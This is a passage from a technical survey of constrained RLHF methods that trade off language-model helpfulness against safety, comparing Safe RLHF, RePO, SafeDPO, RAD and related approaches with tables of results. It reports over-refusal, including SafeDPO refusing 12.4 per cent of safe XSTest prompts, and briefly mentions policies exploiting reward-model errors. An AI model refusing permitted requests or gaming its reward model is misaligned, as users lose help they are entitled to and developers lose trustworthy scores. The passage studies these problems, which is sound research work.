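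The choice of judge could matter more. GPT-4 compared the answers, while the equivalence applies to the reward and cost models' scores. Two policies can get the same scores from those models and still differ in quality, for instance if one has learned to exploit the models' errors.

Incomplete training seems at least as likely. The equivalence describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum, and a run of a few hundred steps may end well before that. A weight that rises while the policy is unsafe and falls afterwards could take the policy along a better path than a constant weight. This would be an advantage in how Safe RLHF trains, but it wouldn't mean that using a threshold avoids the trade-off.

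Later comparisons have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues (2024) used constrained direct preference optimization to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 under a threshold of 0.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Trained on helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |

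*From Liu and colleagues, on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails.*

The policy with a λ of 0.4 ended just inside the limit and was far more helpful than the Safe RLHF model, though the comparison is uneven because the Safe RLHF model started from the older Alpaca-7B. The Safe RLHF model's average cost was −11.64, far below the limit of 0 used in its training, so it probably gave up more helpfulness than the limit required. Different prompts may account for part of the gap, since many of the original training prompts had nothing to do with safety.

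Chittepu and colleagues, however, found that Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and safety best of the methods they tested, including their own. Their method selects among an unchanged model's answers, so Safe RLHF's lead over it mainly reflects the benefit of fine-tuning. None of these later studies uses the same algorithm to train one model with a safety threshold and again with a fixed weight, so the question remains open.

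### Why multipliers oscillate

Even if the right λ exists, a moving multiplier may keep overshooting it instead of settling.

Szepesvári illustrates this with a policy that has two actions and must take the less rewarding one at least half of the time. In simulation, the policy settled when the multiplier changed faster than the policy, but when the speeds were reversed, it kept swinging between always and never taking that action. A policy that adapts quickly can reach the optimum for the current λ, and without a KL penalty that optimum is nearly always one of these two extremes. According to Szepesvári, nearly all constrained reinforcement learning papers that use two speeds make the multiplier the slower one.

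Li and colleagues explain this geometrically. In the simplest problems of this kind, a policy step and a multiplier step together act like a rotation around the solution, and each step also moves slightly outwards. The average over all steps can still converge, but developers release the last policy, not the average. The KL penalty adds curvature in the policy, but the objective remains linear in λ, so the usual guarantees for the last policy don't apply.

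Their remedy is an optimistic method, meaning one that predicts the next step before taking it. In the theoretical version, both the policy and the multiplier make a trial move and then correct it. The version for language models changes only the multiplier's update. If g_t is the current measurement of how far the policy is from the limit, the update uses

2g_t − g_(t−1)

instead of g_t. Suppose the policy was 2 points over the limit at the last step and is 1 point over now. The ordinary method keeps raising λ, since the policy is still over. The optimistic one leaves λ alone, because the policy is on course to reach the limit at the next step.

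The researchers prove that the distance to the optimum shrinks by at least a constant factor per step if the policy can be any probability distribution. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation errors.

They also give a small example with two answers, in which the limit allows the riskier answer at most 30 per cent of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly that often, so the best policy is the reference model itself. The ordinary method oscillated, while the optimistic one converged. A fixed weight of 1 would have solved this problem because it makes the two answers' combined scores equal. But someone would still have to find that weight, and with the example's β of 0.05, a weight of 0.9 would raise the riskier answer's share from 30 to 76 per cent.

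The language-model test used Alpaca-7B and the released Beaver scoring models. The optimistic method met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, while the ordinary method's safety deteriorated. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose settings that would make the ordinary method unstable. Their policy learning rate was about five times that of the original Safe RLHF runs, and their multiplier step size was 12 to 50 times as large. The result is good evidence that optimism makes training more tolerant of large steps, but it doesn't establish that the original runs oscillated.

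### Putting the floor on helpfulness

A developer can instead make the assistant as safe as possible while keeping its average helpfulness above a floor. Latham and Moharrami (2026) did this in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, using about 74,000 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF. They set the floor at 70 per cent of the way from the reference policy's average helpfulness score to the highest average attainable on those pairs.

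| | Reference policy | Trained policy | Trained policy, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | −1.90 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| Helpfulness score | −0.89 | −0.65 | −0.63 |

*From Latham and Moharrami. The floor on helpfulness was −0.647.*

Safety and helpfulness both improved, and the policy ended almost exactly at the floor. An important limitation is the experiment's small scope, since the policy only divided its probability between two existing answers to each prompt, and no language model learned to write better ones. The same simple estimated models also provided both the training signal and the scores used to measure the results.

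Mathematically, the reversal makes little difference. Maximising R − λC gives the same policy as maximising R/λ − C if the developer also divides the KL coefficient by λ. In the three-answer example, a floor of 1.59 on average reward with a KL coefficient of 1.63 gives the same policy as a ceiling of 0 on average cost with a KL coefficient of 1. The two kinds of constraint can therefore produce the same set of policies.

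When the trade-off between helpfulness and safety gets worse, the developer's choice of constraint determines whether users get less helpful answers or more harmful ones. Suppose the full answer is more dangerous than first thought, and its cost rises from 2 to 4. Under the ceiling on cost, the new optimum gives the full answer less often, so the average cost stays at 0 and the average reward falls from 1.59 to 1.23. Under the floor on helpfulness, the average reward stays at 1.59 and the average cost rises from 0 to 0.74.

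## Safety on average or safety in every response

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful answers often, because its safer answers bring the average down. In the three-answer example with a threshold of 0, the policy gives the full, harmful answer about 41 per cent of the time. These answers cost 2 each and add about 0.8 to the average. The refusals, at −2 each, and the cautious answers, at −1 each, subtract the same amount, so the average is 0 and the policy meets the constraint exactly.

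*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in the average. In its example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the average safety requirement even though the second answer is unsafe.

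The problem also occurs in trained models. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the average cost fell to −6.92, but 23 per cent of the answers still scored above zero. Kim and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with their own method, SafeDPO, using an early Beaver cost model as judge. Safe RLHF was safer by average cost, −11.8 against −7.7, but about 9 per cent of its answers scored as unsafe, against 4 per cent for SafeDPO.

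A developer can tighten the threshold. In the three-answer example, moving it to −1 cuts the full answer's share to about 14 per cent, but nearly halves the average reward and makes refusals much more common. The cautious answer is already safe, but replacing it with a refusal lowers the average cost by another point, so a tight limit on the average encourages refusals even when a safe answer exists.

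### Penalising only the violations

Rectified policy optimization, or RePO, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0):

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · E[max(C, 0)].

Answers with costs of −10 and −0.1 now both count as zero, so neither can offset an answer with a positive cost. The average is therefore zero only if the policy never gives an answer with a cost above zero. Dai and colleagues first wrote down this condition for Safe RLHF and then relaxed it.

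At each training step, the algorithm sorts the sampled answers by the sign of their cost C. For safe answers it trains on helpfulness R alone, and for unsafe ones it trains on (R − λC)/(1 + λ). The weight λ grows with the average violation and never falls, up to a ceiling the developer sets.

The table compares this rule with limits on the average in the three-answer example.

| Rule | Refusal | Cautious answer | Full answer | Average reward |
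|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | 24% | 35% | 41% | 1.59 |
| Average cost at most −1 | 43% | 42% | 14% | 0.86 |
| Average cost at most −1.65 | 68% | 31% | 1% | 0.34 |
| Weight of 3.14 on violations only | 27% | 72% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Full answer ruled out | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0.73 |

*Invented scores, with β at 1. Shares are rounded.*

The third and fourth rules both hold the full answer to 1 per cent, but the one that penalises only violations keeps more than twice as much reward and leads to far fewer refusals. A stricter rule therefore doesn't have to make an assistant refuse more.

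This advantage depends on whether the cost model gives each answer's cost the correct sign. If it scored the cautious answer at +0.5 instead of −1, the same weight on violations would raise refusals from 27 to 62 per cent. A small error that changes the sign of a score has little effect on an average, but under this rule it determines whether the answer is penalised.

Peng and colleagues trained two models on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and used the first-round Beaver models to compute the scores. For Alpaca-7B, they used the released policy as the Safe RLHF baseline.

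| Model and training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3B, before | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

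*From Peng and colleagues.*

RePO did better on every measure, but it also ended with a lower average cost, so some of the gain may come simply from pushing harder on safety. Another experiment, which isolates the compensation problem better, started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average limit made the model no safer, while RePO steadily reduced the number of unsafe answers.

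In theory the RePO objective rules out every violation, but the trained models still produced some, which is unsurprising given the ceiling on λ and the limited training. The objective also covers only what the cost model scores as harmful. GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe. The gap between the two columns is too large to ignore, though it isn't a clean measure of the cost model's error, because GPT-4 rated answers to mostly different prompts.

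### Ruling out unsafe answers in the data

SafeDPO aims for the same condition without reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues treat the reward of every unsafe answer as minus infinity. The best policy then gives no probability to unsafe answers and divides it all among the safe ones in proportion to π_ref · e^(R/β), as in the last row of the three-answer table.

To train towards this policy, they edit the helpfulness comparisons using the safety labels. If annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, the safe answer becomes the preferred one. Pairs with two unsafe answers are dropped, and all other pairs stay as they are. They then run direct preference optimization on the edited data, with an optional margin Δ that pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart.

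When the researchers removed the pairs with an unsafe winner without swapping any, the Beaver cost model rated 50.5 per cent of the trained policy's answers safe, compared with about 97 per cent for SafeDPO. Both policies started from Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned on the roughly 27,000 training examples of a PKU-SafeRLHF subset.

The method's guarantee is relative to the safety labels and holds for the exact optimum with unlimited data. It has no cost model for the policy to exploit, which removes one source of error. But the policy is trained directly on annotators' mistakes, and the network must generalize from answers labelled unsafe to similar unlabelled ones.

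Five annotators who rated answers to 100 questions saw almost no difference between SafeDPO, which aims to rule out unsafe answers altogether, and Safe RLHF, which limits how unsafe answers are on average. They judged 94.3 per cent of SafeDPO's answers safe, against 93.2 per cent for Safe RLHF, and found about half of each model's answers helpful. For the fine-tuned starting model, the figures were 43 per cent safe and 87 per cent helpful.

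### A separate limit for each prompt

Compensation can happen between prompts as well as between answers to one prompt. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, address this with pointwise constraints, which apply to each training example separately. They fine-tune a model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference under two conditions:

π(refusal | x) ≥ ε_U for every unsafe prompt x;
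π(refusal | x) ≤ ε_H for every safe prompt x.

Each example has its own multiplier, which grows while the policy violates that example's limit. Prompts whose limits are hard to meet therefore get more weight, and easy ones get little. Some limits may be impossible to meet, perhaps because a label is wrong, so a second version of the method can relax individual limits in exchange for a penalty.

They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with about 12,000 safety examples from BeaverTails and 1,000 ordinary instructions. Among the worst 5 per cent of test examples, the constraint measure averaged 0.09, compared with 0.31 under an average limit and 0.32 under a fixed penalty. The model refused every harmful prompt in a held-out set, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5 per cent. The win rate fell by 9 per cent when models trained with an average limit or the other baselines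 refused as reliably.

Tightening the average limit may not reduce the largest violations. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues tried tighter average limits and larger fixed penalties. Both reduced the typical violation but left the largest ones nearly unchanged. They report this test only for ranking, so it is less certain that the result holds equally for safety.

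The same study trained SafeDPO as a baseline, and the Beaver cost model rated only 45 to 47 per cent of its answers harmless, compared with 97 per cent in the SafeDPO paper. The setups differed, and the results varied by 20 to 30 points between runs. The gap is better evidence of how sensitive these methods are to their data and settings than of the best SafeDPO can do.

The limits apply to the training prompts. The test results suggest that they also hold for new prompts, but the researchers leave it to later work to prove how closely. They define safety on an unsafe prompt as a high probability of refusing, so if someone labelled the fireworks request unsafe, the safe partial answer would count against the policy.

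### Firmer limits on the average

Certifiable Safe RLHF sounds like a guarantee for every answer, but it isn't one. Pandit and colleagues maximise

E[R] − λ · max(E[C] − d, 0),

where d is the threshold and λ a fixed penalty. RePO takes the maximum for each answer and then averages, whereas here the averaging comes first, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. The researchers say plainly that they enforce safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", because a limit on the worst answer would make training brittle.

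Their choice of cost limits compensation more than the penalty does. The cost is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an answer is unsafe. Because no answer can score below zero, a very safe refusal can't offset a harmful answer. If the average is at most 0.05, at most a tenth of the answers can score 0.5 or higher. Compensation therefore comes mainly from costs that can fall far below zero, and less from averaging itself. Even with this cost, a low average can hide a rare type of prompt on which the policy always fails.

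The "certifiable" part is a theorem stating that the best policy exceeds the threshold by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. With rewards of up to 3 and an ε of 0.05, λ would have to be at least 60. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment and didn't compute R_max, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they trained. On 120 jailbreak prompts, their classifier rated 14 of the new policy's answers unsafe, compared with 98 for Safe RLHF. The same classifier had supplied the training signal, so the comparison somewhat favors the new policy.

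High-confidence Safe RLHF, from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keeps the average limit but accounts for the chance that a finite sample makes a policy look safer than it is. The requirement is

Pr(E[C] ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability applies to repeated runs of the whole procedure, not to individual answers. If δ is 0.1, each run has at most a 10% chance of releasing a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ.

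The developer sets some prompts aside and trains the policy on the others. To be deliberately pessimistic, training requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay within the limit. The trained policy then answers the reserved prompts, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the base model.

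This deals with sampling error but does not prevent low-cost answers from compensating for high-cost ones. With 4,000 reserved prompts and δ set to 0.1, a policy in the three-answer example would pass with an average cost of about −0.04 while giving the full answer about 40 per cent of the time.

The researchers ran the procedure 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it never returned a policy over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 runs without a failure would occur only about 4 per cent of the time, so the result fits the guarantee. In single runs on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method met all five thresholds from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

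The guarantee depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as in training. The researchers acknowledge that this mix may change as people rephrase requests to evade detection. The guarantee also depends on the zero point of their cost model, which is arbitrary.

### Comparing whole distributions

An average can also hide a few very harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues introduced risk-sensitive alignment via dominance (RAD) in the 2026 study in which they retrained Safe RLHF on Qwen2.5-3B. RAD aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the new policy's answers exceed any given cost level no more often than a reference policy's answers do.

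The constraint used in training is weaker than that:

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ.

The measure adds up the improvements and leaves out any part of the distribution that got worse. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 4, while the new policy's costs are −20 and 5. The improvement is 20 on half of the distribution, or 10 overall, which meets the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the more harmful half has become worse. Chittepu and colleagues note that their measure doesn't by itself guarantee dominance, but they expect the neglected part to shrink as training proceeds.

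A weighting function w(q) can focus the constraint on the most harmful answers. One choice, conditional value at risk, counts only a chosen fraction of the answers, starting from the worst. Making safe answers safer then doesn't help satisfy the constraint, which prevents most of the compensation in the example above.

The experiments, each run with three random seeds, suggest that the weighting matters more than dominance itself. Equal weights produced 92 per cent safe answers, about the same as Safe RLHF's 93 per cent. Conditional value at risk produced 97 per cent, but it had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and won fewer helpfulness comparisons against it. Three other weightings that emphasise the harmful end reached about 96 per cent without a clear loss of helpfulness.

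These figures come from the cost model used in training, whose zero is again arbitrary. The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The best variants won about 28 to 30 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost about 20 per cent and tied the rest. Even perfect dominance would show only that one model is safer than another, as would a margin over a reference model.

### Which rules reduce to one weight

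The relocation argument, which turns a limit on average cost into a fixed weight, applies fully to Certifiable Safe RLHF. In the three-answer example with a threshold of 0, every fixed penalty above 0.61 leads to the same optimum as Safe RLHF, with 41 per cent full answers. Raising the penalty further does not change the optimum, because the penalty applies only while the average cost is over the limit.

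RePO and SafeDPO reduce to one weight too, but on a different quantity. RePO's weight applies to the violation max(C, 0). For SafeDPO, Kim and colleagues show that subtracting a large enough constant K from the reward of every unsafe answer keeps the total probability of such answers below any chosen ε. It is enough that

K ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β ln((1 − δ)/δ) + β ln((1 − ε)/ε),

where δ is here the least probability that the reference model gives to safe answers on any prompt. In the three-answer example δ is 2/3, so a K of 6.9 holds the full answer below 1 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues reach the same objective from another direction and show that SafeDPO's margin corresponds to such a penalty. They found very large penalties numerically unstable, so they also swap and drop pairs and use a moderate value.

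No finite weight brings the probability to exactly zero. A limit of zero on the average violation fails the strict feasibility condition that the relocation argument depends on, because violations can't be negative and so their average can't fall below zero. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason for replacing an ordinary multiplier with a penalty that only grows.

The remaining methods don't reduce to a single weight on cost. Pointwise constraints need a multiplier for every prompt. High-confidence training uses the standard deviation of all the costs, so the value of one answer depends on the others. Its final test, though, would work just as well on a policy trained with a fixed weight. RAD's weighting also makes the value of one answer depend on the others. With equal weights, however, RAD becomes a limit on average cost if the new policy is better at every point of the distribution,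 which may be why that version performed so much like Safe RLHF.

### What happens to over-refusal

Few of these studies measured over-refusal. The clearest result is for SafeDPO, which Kim and colleagues tested on XSTest with GPT-5.1 as judge.

| Method | Over-refusal, safe prompts | Harmless answers, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization, helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
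| Direct preference optimization, harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

*From Kim and colleagues. Over-refusal includes partial refusals.*

SafeDPO eliminated the harmful answers but refused almost four times as many safe prompts as Safe RLHF. The researchers attribute this to the hard constraint, which makes the policy cautious about prompts that merely look dangerous. But the optimal policy under that constraint does not need to refuse safe requests. The training data may matter as much. When a pair contains one safe and one unsafe answer, the safe one is always preferred, and on a harmful prompt it will often be a refusal, so the network can easily learn to refuse anything with similar wording.

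Certifiable Safe RLHF didn't show this increase. As judged by humans, its policy wrongly refused 25 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, compared with 29 for Safe RLHF, and correctly refused 191 of its 200 unsafe prompts, compared with 179. Safe RLHF's wrongful refusal rate of 11.6 per cent is well above the 3.2 per cent in the other study, so rates from different papers aren't comparable.

The main experiments for RePO, high-confidence Safe RLHF and RAD include no over-refusal test, and, as with Llama 2, average helpfulness scores can't replace one. Hounie and colleagues capped refusals on safe prompts during training, but measured the effect on ordinary instructions, not on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

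A developer can also limit over-refusal explicitly. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) does this for models that answer questions about images, with two limits:

average probability of harmful help on harmful prompts ≤ ε_h;
average probability of refusal on benign prompts ≤ ε_r.

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1 and cover separate sets of prompts, so refusing more benign prompts can't help the policy meet the first limit. The model that estimates these probabilities rates only the answer, not whether the prompt is harmful, because rating prompts for harm tends to flag benign requests and would push the policy towards refusing everything. The dataset determines which prompts count as harmful, so someone has to sort borderline requests like the fireworks one before training, as with DeepSeek-R1.
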